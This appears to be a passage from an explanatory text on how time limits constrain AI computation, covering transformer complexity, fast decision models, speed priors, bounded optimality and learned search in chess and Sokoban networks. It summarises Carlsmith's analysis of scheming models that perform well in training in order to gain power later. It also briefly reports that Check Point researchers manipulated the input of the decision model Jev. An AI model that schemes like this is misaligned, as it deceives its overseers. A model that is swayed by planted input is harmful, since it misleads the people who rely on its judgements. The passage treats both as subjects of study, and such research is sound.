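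William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in *TC⁰*, the class of problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size and constant depth with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. The gates may have any number of inputs, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers grows only with log n, where n is the input length. A number with c × log₂ n bits has at most nᶜ possible values, so a table of polynomial size can replace any operation on a few such numbers. Attention also adds up n numbers, which circuits with majority gates can do in constant depth. Stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant.

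Tracking the ball in a shell game is probably outside TC⁰. A ball is under one of five cups, and the input lists n shuffles, each of which may rearrange all five. The answer is the ball's final position. A finite automaton solves this with one look-up per shuffle. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that problems of this kind are as hard as any in *NC¹*, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. Transformers with a fixed number of layers have been proven to lie in TC⁰, so if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, none of them can solve the task for every n. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller, but nobody has proved it, or even ruled out that TC⁰ contains all of NP.

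A fixed depth may be enough for inputs of moderate length. The network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results the same way, and so on. Ten rounds handle 1,000 shuffles, and 20 a million. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that shallow transformers can learn shortcuts of this sort, but that these were brittle on inputs unlike those in training.

#### Intermediate tokens

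A transformer gets more serial steps by writing out intermediate results. Generating each token takes a pass through all L layers, and the next pass can use that token as input, so generating T tokens takes about T × L layers in sequence. In the shell game, the network can write down the ball's position after each shuffle.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal analysed how the number of intermediate tokens affects what a transformer can compute on an input of length n. If the number of tokens grows only as log n, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can do anything that a finite automaton can. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The same year, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers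 on shuffles of five objects and found that intermediate tokens greatly improved accuracy.

But a fixed deadline limits how many tokens the agent can generate. At 8 ms per token, as in the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter network, writing one position for each of 1,000 shuffles takes 8 seconds. A network that answers without intermediate tokens has a guaranteed running time for a given input length, but that guarantee is lost if the network can write an unlimited number of them.

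#### Deeper and looped transformers

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can do everything finite automata can, including the shell game, and can tell whether a path connects two points in a network. Under standard unproved assumptions, fixed-depth transformers can do neither. Doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of layers, so this takes far less time than generating an intermediate token for every step.

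The extra layers don't need their own parameters. A *looped* transformer runs the same block of layers several times. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues found that on addition and other reasoning problems, a small block looped several times nearly matched an ordinary network with the same total depth. Looping reduces the memory needed for parameters, but running 12 layers four times still means computing 48 layers in sequence.

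In another 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal determined what such networks can do when they also receive *padding*, blank tokens that give them more room to work in parallel. With a fixed number of layers and polynomial padding, they solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If the number of loops may also grow as a power of log n, they solve exactly the problems in *NC*, the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows as a power of log n. Theorists believe, again without proof, that some problems in P aren't in NC. One candidate is working out the output of an arbitrary circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. If they are right, some polynomial-time functions need long chains of steps even when a polynomial number of processors work in parallel.

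#### Recurrent networks and state-space models

A *recurrent network* reads its input one item at a time and updates a fixed-size internal state. Its number of serial steps grows with the length of the input, so it can track the cups. A recurrent network suits an agent whose observations arrive one by one, because it has already processed the earlier observations and needs only one update for each new one. A transformer with attention, by contrast, compares each new token with all the stored ones.

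The fixed-size state is also a limitation, and proving this requires no assumption. A network with a 1,000-bit state has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so after reading a random 1,020-bit sequence, it can reproduce the sequence correctly at most one time in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Transformers are better at copying because they keep all the earlier tokens.

Ordinary recurrent networks are slow to train because their steps must run in order, even when the whole sequence is available. *State-space models* change the state only by multiplying it by numbers or matrices and adding a term that depends on the input. Processors can combine such steps in pairs, so training runs in parallel. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved that common versions, including Mamba, are also in TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, these models can't track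 the cups for sequences of every length either, even though they have a state.

The restriction depends on which multiplications the model allows. A model whose state is a single number can record whether an odd number of switches are on by starting at 1 and multiplying by −1 for each switch that is on. If it allows only multipliers between 0 and 1, it can't reverse the sign. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed that allowing negative multipliers lets such models solve this task, and that richer matrices let them track more complicated states. The update rule of RWKV-7 (2025), a recurrent language model, can follow any finite automaton and still allows parallel training. An agent can therefore do a short, fixed amount of computation per observation and still track a state through a long history.

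### Decision models

A *decision model* guarantees speed by restricting the answer. The user supplies material, such as a customer's message, along with questions and a list of permitted answers to each. The model returns a probability for every permitted answer and writes no text. With 1,000 input tokens, the 8-billion-parameter network would take about 80 ms to do this, compared with 4.1 seconds for a 500-token answer.

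TypeSafe, an American start-up, released the first well-known model of this kind, Jev, on 15 September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by the company's founder, states that Jev does not generate text but is two orders of magnitude faster than existing language models on the quick judgements it is meant for. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), its main types of question ask for a choice among named options, a score on a scale, or the probability that a statement is true. Jev answers all the questions in a request independently and in parallel, so no answer can build on another.

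Large companies followed within weeks. Goldstuck, in *Decision engines are the next big hype*, recounts that OpenAI announced its Decisions API on 29 September and that AWS released Strands Decider 2B, a free model for choosing the next step in a workflow, on 1 October. Cloudflare released two models the same day, Clef with 27 billion parameters and Clef-flash with 9 billion. Microsoft-Decision-1 appeared by mid-October. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports that Microsoft trained it from Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, to score all answers in a single pass.

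The companies charge for input and not for output:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Speed, according to its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.042 | 70–500 ms |
| OpenAI Decisions API | $0.10 | 100–180 ms on some tasks |
| Clef | $0.24 | 209 ms (median) |
| Clef-flash | $0.038 | 39 ms (median) |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | $0.042 | about 35 times as fast as GPT-6 Sol |

The figures for the two Clef models come from Cloudflare's *Workers AI Changelog*. ynet's *בלי הזיות* reports TypeSafe's price and response times, and Smith gives Microsoft's claims. OpenAI's price comes from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). OpenAI's latency comes from UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, which relays an interview with OpenAI's head of API, who said the same tasks had previously taken one to three seconds.

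The latencies that makers report aren't comparable with one another. Cloudflare measured a median of 524 ms for Jev, while Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured 92 ms per task for Jev 1.14. The tests differed in their tasks, and possibly in the version of Jev and the distance to the servers. Even 39 ms is nearly two of the robot arm's control periods, so most of these models are fast enough for software and conversation but too slow to issue the arm's motor commands.

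A single pass also takes longer on longer inputs. After Cloudflare made Clef faster, its median latency was 152 ms for about 800 input tokens, 305 ms for 3,400 and 1,635 ms for 16,000. Guaranteeing a response time therefore requires limiting the length of the input as well as the output. Jev accepts at most 64,000 tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*.

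#### What the restriction rules out

A decision model can't return an answer that the user didn't list. It also can't output an intermediate result and use it in the next step, so the limits on fixed-depth transformers apply to any decision model that is a transformer and answers in one pass. Cloudflare has a related model, Clairic, which fills in fields such as dates and totals in one pass. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare bets you're overpaying an LLM to read your invoices* (2026) describes Clairic as reliable on calculations of one or two steps but not on longer chains of dependent arithmetic, for which Cloudflare recommends ordinary code. Too few serial steps would explain this, though inadequate training could too.

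The user can add "none of these" to the list of options. *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) tested this on Microsoft-Decision-1, Clef, Clef-flash and Perplexity's Decider. When the right answer was missing, all four chose "none of these" every time. In a second test, they had to distinguish a missing answer from insufficient information. Of the 12 cases where the answer was missing, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Clef-flash correctly identified all 12, Decider 9 and Clef 4.

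A model limited to a fixed list of answers can still choose a wrong one. Almeida writes that Jev can't hallucinate, which is true only in the sense that it can't make up text. Goldstuck reports that researchers at the security company Check Point altered the material Jev was judging and got it to rate a risky investment as safer than it was.

#### Independent tests of accuracy and calibration

A program usually acts on a decision model's answer only if the probability is high enough, and otherwise passes the question to a person or a slower model. The probabilities therefore have to be *calibrated*, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis tests accuracy and calibration together. If the model gives its chosen answer probability p, the question scores

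50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²),

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At p = 0.9, a right answer scores 99.5 and a wrong one 9.5. At p = 0.6, the scores are 92 and 32, so a model that is often wrong gains by stating lower probabilities.

In the November 2026 edition, the best decision models, Drex Max and GLiDE, scored 73. Two language models that could write out their reasoning scored slightly higher, Claude Haiku 5.5 with 77 and GPT-6 Luna with 76. Drex Max took 275 ms per task, compared with 11.34 seconds for Luna and 32.65 seconds for Haiku. The accuracy gap was wider on documents that required 15 correct answers each. Drex Max got 97% of individual answers right and Haiku 99%, but Drex Max got only 63% of documents entirely right, compared with 92% for Haiku. Small losses in accuracy per answer compound when a task needs many correct answers. If errors are independent,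 97% accuracy per answer gives a 0.97¹⁵, or 63%, chance of getting all 15 right.

Rewording a question or reordering its options should not change the answer. When Artificial Analysis varied questions in this way, Clef kept its answer on only 67% of them, and Drex Max on 91%.

Abnormal, an email security company, tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on attacks and on harmless messages that resemble them. Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* reports that Jev was the best calibrated. Large language models were in the middle, even when instructed to give honest probabilities, and the small open decision models were the worst. So restricting the output to a list of probabilities doesn't in itself make those probabilities well calibrated.

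Abnormal also measured how many attacks each model caught when 99% of the emails it flagged had to be real attacks. A small open decision model, kev-4b, caught 7%. Further training on 60,000 examples, which cost about $200, raised this to 66% without making the model slower, so its class of functions included a much better detector than the original training had found. But the further training also roughly halved the model's score for naming the type of attack, a task the new examples didn't cover.

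Probabilities can also be useful for ranking when their values can't be used directly. Zinner asked the models whether they had enough information to answer a question. Clef-flash was the best at ranking answerable questions above the others, but it gave all 120 answerable ones a probability below 50%, so a program with a 50% cutoff would have rejected them all. Another of Zinner's tests was to pick important stories for a newsletter. The newsletter's own scoring code found 50 of the 59 important stories, and Jev found 39. The labels came from the newsletter's earlier decisions, which may have favoured its own code, but simple rules that run faster than any neural network were good enough for this task.

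## Penalising running time instead of capping it

Restricting a hypothesis class to fast functions caps running time and excludes every function above the limit, however accurate. The alternative is to allow slow functions but penalise them for their running time, so that a slow function can still be chosen if it is accurate enough. The theory of such penalties starts from two learners that have no time limit.

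### Learners with no time limit

Ray Solomonoff described the first of them, a predictor, in 1964. Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, reads its program bit by bit, and a coin flip decides each bit. Let M(x) be the probability that it prints something beginning with x. Then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. To get the probability of the next symbol, the predictor divides M(x followed by that symbol) by M(x).

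Suppose the predictor has seen "01" ten times in a row. A program that prints "01" for ever might be 20 bits long, while one that prints these 20 symbols and then only 1s might take 45 bits. The first program gets 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as much weight, so the predictor is almost certain that a 0 comes next.

Solomonoff's predictor works for any sequence that comes from a computable probability distribution. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) restates the standard guarantee that if someone who knows the distribution has an expected loss of L, the predictor's expected loss is at most L plus an amount on the order of √L. But no computer can calculate the predictor's prior, M, exactly. Some programs run for ever without printing anything, and Turing's result about halting implies that no general procedure can identify them all.

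In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) extended the idea from predictions to actions. His agent, AIXI, treats every program as a possible environment. It discards programs that contradict its observations, gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under that weighting. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but AIXI is incomputable.

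Hutter's example of the RSA cryptosystem shows that AIXI's definition does not penalise running time at all. The function that decrypts a message from the public key alone can be described briefly as factoring the key and then decrypting. AIXI would therefore need very little data to learn this function, even though factoring is so slow that running it would take an infeasible amount of time.

### Levin's measure

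Leonid Levin proposed a way to charge for time in the same currency as length. His measure of a string x is

Kt(x) = min over p of (|p| + log₂ t(p, x)),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

The logarithm comes from a method of blind search. In phase i, the search runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps. In phase 12, for example, a 2-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 10-bit program gets 4. A program that needs t steps finishes in phase i exactly when |p| + log₂ t is at most i. Phase i takes i × 2ⁱ steps in total, so each extra point in Levin's measure roughly doubles the time needed to find the program.

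Levin's measure therefore mainly reflects how long it takes to find an answer once. Trying about 2^|p| programs for about t steps each takes about 2^|p| · t steps in total, and the base-2 logarithm of that is |p| + log t. For an agent that has already found its program and must run it every 20 ms, the number of programs it might have tried no longer matters.

### The Speed Prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Speed Prior* (2002) applies a charge of this kind to Solomonoff's predictor. Filan, Hutter and Leike analysed it together with a simpler variant of their own, which replaces M with

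S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

A program that takes twice as long gets half the weight. Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to replacing 2^(−|p|) with 2^(−2|p|), so it penalises program length more heavily. In both versions, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most about 1/t.

Filan and colleagues proved the first bounds on how well such predictors perform. If a deterministic polynomial-time program generates the sequence, the number of errors each version makes grows only as log n, where n is the number of symbols. For random sequences whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, the variant's extra loss grows at most as √(n log n), so the extra loss per symbol shrinks towards zero. It is an open question whether Schmidhuber's version also predicts random sequences well.

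Suppose the machine described earlier, which stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits, has 1,000 bits of code and takes 2³⁰ steps to print the whole sequence. The program that contains the right seed then scores 1,000 + 128 + 30 = 1,158 under Levin's measure. The bound for the variant is 2 × ln 2 × 1,158, or about 1,600 errors in a million predictions, whereas any fast predictor makes about 500,000.

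The Speed Prior penalises the running time of the programs that might have produced the data, not the time spent weighing them up, so it is not itself a fast predictor. In the worst case, the algorithms that Filan and colleagues give take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the variant.

They also prove that no polynomial-time program can closely approximate either version. If one could, we could build a sequence in which each bit is whichever value that program considers less likely. The sequence would take polynomial time to compute, so by the error bound the predictor should make few mistakes on it. But by construction it gets every bit wrong. The same argument shows that no polynomial-time predictor can succeed on all polynomial-time sequences.

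Filan and colleagues compare their variant of the Speed Prior with a predictor that Vladimir Vovk proposed in 1989, for which the designer fixes a polynomial time limit in advance. This cap lets Vovk's predictor run in polynomial time, but the predictor is guaranteed to work only for sources that stay within the limit. The Speed Prior doesn't need a preset limit, but nobody can compute it fast enough to use it.

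### AIXItl

Hutter made AIXI computable by capping the programs it considers at l bits and t steps per action. In the resulting agent, AIXItl, each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow from its own behaviour. A program could get its action chosen by overestimating, so before AIXItl starts acting, it searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate. Then, each time it acts, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

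Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these justified estimates, as any single program that satisfies the same limits and has a short enough proof. This guarantee covers a very wide range of designs, but it leaves out programs whose good performance is too hard to prove. Hutter accepts that such programs may exist.

Each step takes on the order of t × 2ˡ computation. With l = 100, enough for about 12 characters of text, the factor 2ˡ is about 10³⁰. Running that many programs one after another for 20 ms each, the robot arm's control period, would take about 8 × 10²⁰ years for a single action. Hutter calls the factor unreasonably large. The search through proofs before the first step normally takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

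Every candidate meets the time limit t, but the agent that chooses among them exceeds it by a factor of 2ˡ. Ordinary training also compares many functions, but it does so before the agent starts work, and the agent then runs only one of them.

### A price and a cap choose differently

Suppose two programs give equally good answers. One is a table of 10,000 bits that answers in 2¹⁰ steps. The other is a 500-bit search that takes 2⁴⁰ steps. Adding length and the logarithm of running time gives

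- 10,000 + 10 = 10,010 for the table
- 500 + 40 = 540 for the search

so the search wins easily under Levin's measure. At a billion steps a second, the table answers in about a microsecond and the search in 18 minutes. A cap of 2²⁰ steps, about a millisecond, excludes the search and leaves the table.

Changing the numbers a little would not change the result, because the search would have to take more than 2⁹⁵¹⁰ steps before the table scored better. A logarithmic penalty on running time is therefore too weak for an agent with a deadline.

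A penalty can also be linear, so that every second adds the same amount. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare a linear penalty with a deadline for an agent that has several decision procedures, where procedure i takes time tᵢ and gives an answer of quality qᵢ. With a fixed deadline, the best choice is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a fixed penalty c per unit of time, such as the fare for a waiting taxi, the best choice is the procedure with the highest value of qᵢ − c × tᵢ.

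In one example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the second is the best choice. With a penalty of 0.05 per second instead, the third is best, because the net values (quality minus penalty) are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35. If the penalty rises above 0.10 per second, all three net values are negative and no procedure is worth running.

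The deadline may also be uncertain. Russell and Subramanian's main illustration is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and must route each letter before the next one arrives, which can't be predicted exactly. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a late answer is worth nothing. If the agent runs only one procedure, its expected value is the chance of finishing in time multiplied by the value of its answer, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the three procedures. The second is best again. Each extra second of computation raises the chance of missing the deadline, so the uncertainty penalises running time.

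Real agents face both penalties and caps on running time. The regret from delay that Riemer and colleagues calculated is a penalty, since every extra frame of latency loses a little more reward. The collider's filter has a cap, because the record of a crossing disappears after 4 µs. A designer who applies a penalty where there is a cap, or a cap where there is a penalty, will choose the wrong function, as with the 18-minute search.

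### Bounded optimality

More broadly, Russell and Subramanian propose changing what counts as an ideal agent. The classical ideal is *perfect rationality*, which means taking the action with the highest expected utility at every moment. No real machine can do this except in the simplest environments, because the situation changes before the machine has worked out the best action.

Much of AI research, they say, has therefore aimed at *calculative rationality*, which means that a program eventually returns the action that would have been best when it began computing. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, in which case it loses on time.

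Their alternative is *bounded optimality*. Take a machine M, the set of all programs that M can run, and an environment E. Let V(l, M, E) be the utility that results when program l runs on M in E, including the effects of every delay. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

the one with the highest value among all programs for that machine. Such a program always exists when the set is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power 67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess.

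Bounded optimality is different from getting as close as possible to the ideal answer. A chess program that searches depth-first follows each line of play to its end before turning to the next. With unlimited time it plays perfectly. If we stop it after three minutes, it will have examined a tiny part of what can follow its first candidate move and nothing about the others. A program that looks a few moves ahead and then makes a rough estimate plays far better in the same time, although even unlimited time would not generally let it find the perfect move. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but do not claim to have proved, that programs designed for calculative rationality are often poor starting points for agents with deadlines.

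The definition also judges a whole program by its results, so it counts the time the program spends choosing what to compute. This differs from choosing the best computation separately for each decision, which can be harder than solving the original problem.

Bounded optimality suits the agents in this field because it takes the machine and the environment as given and penalises running time only through its effects on the outcome. However, it provides no method for finding the optimal program. Russell and Subramanian can construct one for the letter sorter because they assume a short list of procedures with known speeds and qualities. Nobody can construct one for playing chess or working in a kitchen, where training is a search for a good program with no guarantee of finding the best.

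### Does time pressure favour stored rules?

A time limit may also affect how a learned function works internally. A network that solves mazes could store a rule for every situation, or it could use a general procedure that explores possible paths each time. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the second kind of function a *mesa-optimiser*, because it runs its own search for the output that best meets some objective. They worry that this objective could differ from the one its designers trained it on.

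Their argument compares a function that stores good responses found during training with one that searches for a good response when it runs. The searching function is usually shorter, so a penalty on length favours it. For example, the directions for one long maze may take more space than a program that solves all mazes. A penalty on running time favours stored responses, because the work of finding them is finished before the function runs.

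The paper includes a toy model. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each needing its own response. Training can apply P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidate responses. Producing a function that performs x bits of search takes f(x) of these, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Search contributes its full x bits to every situation because it works only on the one at hand.

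Suppose P is a million and f(x) is 1,000x. With 100 kinds of situation, each bit of search reduces stored preparation by 1,000/100 = 10 bits, so training does best with no search. With 100,000 kinds, each bit of search reduces stored preparation by only 0.01 bits, so search is well worth using.

Suppose we add a 20 ms time limit to this model. If the function tries options one by one at a microsecond each, it can try 20,000 options, or about 14 bits of search. With 100,000 kinds of situation, the total is about 24 bits, compared with 10 from stored rules alone. The cap limits how much the function can search but doesn't favour searching less. A penalty on running time would, since each further bit doubles the number of options to try.

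Hubinger and colleagues present all this as a hypothesis. They also point out that a network with memory can save intermediate results between steps, which gives it more time to finish a search and so weakens the effect of a time limit.

#### The speed argument about scheming

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers the related argument that if training favours speed, it should disfavour *schemers*, his term for models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and check whether the time has come to act on that goal. A model that simply aims for good results in training needs none of this extra reasoning.

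Simplicity, by contrast, could favour a schemer. Many different goals would lead a schemer to do well in training, so training could settle on one that takes fewer parameters to represent. Carlsmith makes a rough comparison for a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If deciding to do well in training takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of a trillion-parameter model's parameters, so a simpler goal saves no more than that. He concludes that the speed disadvantage probably outweighs the simplicity advantage.

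The percentages measure different things, and nobody knows how training would trade one for the other. Carlsmith calls the calculation very initial and hazy. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or do it once and remember the result. He adds that both effects may be too small to influence training, compared with details such as when the developers stop it.

#### A fixed-size network always takes the same time

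A more basic objection applies to both arguments. A network with a fixed number of layers takes the same time to run whether its parameters implement stored rules, a search or nothing useful, so training cannot make it faster by removing the search.

The remaining drawback of search is that it takes up layers that could do something else, which matters only if the network has a better use for them. Carlsmith's 0.1% is a loss of this kind, since he counts computation that could have gone towards better results. The limit on serial steps also restricts deep searches more than broad ones, because a network can examine many moves in parallel within one layer but generally needs further layers to follow the consequences of one move after another. On this view, a fixed-size network may well contain search, but only of limited depth.

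### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a convenient test of this. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with an explicit search over future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, with the search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in a single pass.

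The experiment used about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 that each have one winning move, that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker network did not. Simple rules were least likely to be enough in these positions. If each player's turn counts as one move, the third move of a solution is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about that third move and use it to choose the first.

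To test this, they altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's choice a lot but the weaker network's only a little. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced its internal values for one square with those from the altered position. Replacing the layer 10 values for the square where the third move lands cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 unrelated squares cut them by only 0.55 on average.

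A second experiment looked at how information moves between squares. One attention head often carries it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that one attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a simple readout to predict the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a readout trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

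Together these results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. They come from positions chosen to need look-ahead, so they don't show how often the network relies on it in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.

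#### When stored preferences win

The network can find the right move internally and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its strength rose quickly over the first few layers, changed little in the middle ones, and rose sharply again towards the end. After 11 of the 15 layers it played at a rating of 1,082, and after all 15 at 2,268. The last few layers therefore greatly improve its play overall, but they also lose some correct solutions. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that an earlier layer solved but the final output got wrong. Nearly half of these solutions end in checkmate.

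Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as before, though its effects were somewhat smaller. The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Yet its separate estimate of who will win was higher for the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. They suggest that the late layers hold a learned preference for safe play that overrides the look-ahead. When they pushed the network's internal values away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

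That figure needs some caution, because pushing the network towards aggressive play favours sacrifices whether or not it has looked ahead. But the look-ahead tests and the push both suggest that the network contains a short search as well as stored rules, and that the stored rules determine its move in these positions.

### Planning in a Sokoban network

Researchers understand the search inside one smaller network in more detail. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this recurrent network, whose three layers run three times before every move. Each move therefore gets nine sequential layers of computation, but the network keeps its internal state from one move to the next. The network learned by trial and error, without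 a built-in planner.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of this design plans. Its internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board. In 59 of these, the path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a certain direction. The network draws short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets, then extends them square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so another path can take its place. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

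To check that the network depends on these plans, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger effect was not only due to there being more path channels. Changing the values in the channels for box movements made the player take a different action in 86.3% of attempts. Four other networks, trained separately, contained the same kinds of mechanism.

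Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an actual example of the mesa-optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues had described as a possibility. The label is open to dispute because there is no agreed definition of an optimiser, but the network does build, compare and discard plans. Part of its objective is built into the way it searches. Training penalised every step, but the plan values don't record path length. The network tends to choose short paths because they are the first to connect a box with a target.

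Nine layers per move are too few to plan a whole level, so the network spreads the work over several moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead, and gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. Feeding the network the first image ten times before it had to move raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. In normal play, the computation per move is capped, so the network gets extra time by walking in circles at the start of a level. Training encouraged this habit even though every step reduces the reward by 0.1 points.

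## How much accuracy speed costs

A function with less time to compute is usually less accurate, but one that takes longer gives an answer about an older state of the world. Comparing two functions in a real-time environment requires measuring both effects on the same scale.

### Capability and delay loss

Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, split a function's performance into two parts. Its capability C(f) is the average score that the function f would get if the environment waited for it. Its actual performance J(f) is the average score it gets while the environment keeps changing. The difference is the delay loss Λ(f), so

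J(f) = C(f) − Λ(f).

Take a strong, slow function T and a weaker, faster function S. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

J(T) − J(S) = [C(T) − C(S)] − [Λ(T) − Λ(S)].

The faster function performs better when this difference is negative, which happens when

Λ(T) − Λ(S) > C(T) − C(S).

A small network outperforms a large one when the large network's extra loss from delay exceeds its lead in capability. Suppose that, if computation took no time, a large network would steer a car round 90 of 100 obstacles and a small one round 75. If delay makes the large network hit 30 of the obstacles it would have avoided, and the small one 5, the large network avoids 60 and the small one 70. The large network's extra loss of 25 exceeds its lead of 15.

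The equation doesn't predict anything by itself, because finding Λ requires measuring C and J. The delay loss depends on the machine and the environment as well as the function. Riemer and colleagues' regret theorem does bound the loss in advance, using the latency and how predictable the environment is.

### A worked example

If we assume how accuracy improves with computing time, we can calculate the best time to spend. The model here is illustrative, and its numbers are not measurements. A car estimates the position of a cyclist. After t seconds of computation, its estimate of where the cyclist was at the moment of observation is off by a/t metres, where a is a constant. Meanwhile the cyclist moves at v metres per second and covers v × t metres. In the worst case the two errors add up:

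E(t) = a/t + v × t.

The first term is an approximation error, because a limit on t excludes every function that needs longer. The second is a staleness error. Setting the derivative −a/t² + v to zero gives the best computing time and the least error:

t = √(a/v) and E = 2√(av).

With a = 0.02 metre-seconds (m·s) and v = 2 m/s, the best computing time is 100 ms. Each term then contributes 0.2 m, for a total error of 0.4 m. If the cyclist moves four times as fast, at 8 m/s, the car's best computing time halves to 50 ms, but its error still doubles to 0.8 m.

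The error changes little near the best computing time. At 2 m/s, computing for either 50 or 200 ms gives an error of 0.5 m, a quarter more than the minimum. At 10 ms or one second, the error is 2.02 m, about five times the minimum. A designer therefore only needs to get the computing time roughly right.

A processor twice as fast does the same computation in half the time, which halves a. The best time falls to 71 ms and the smallest error to 0.28 m, so doubling the speed reduces the error only by a factor of √2. Halving the error would take a processor four times as fast. The best function for the faster processor does about 41% more computation, because using some of the extra speed for accuracy reduces the error more than using all of it for a quicker answer.

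In this model, the car uses each answer only at the moment it arrives. If the car instead runs the function continuously and keeps each answer until the next one is ready, the answer's age rises from t to 2t and averages 1.5t. Replacing v with 1.5v in the formulas gives a best time of 82 ms and an error of 0.49 m for the slower cyclist.

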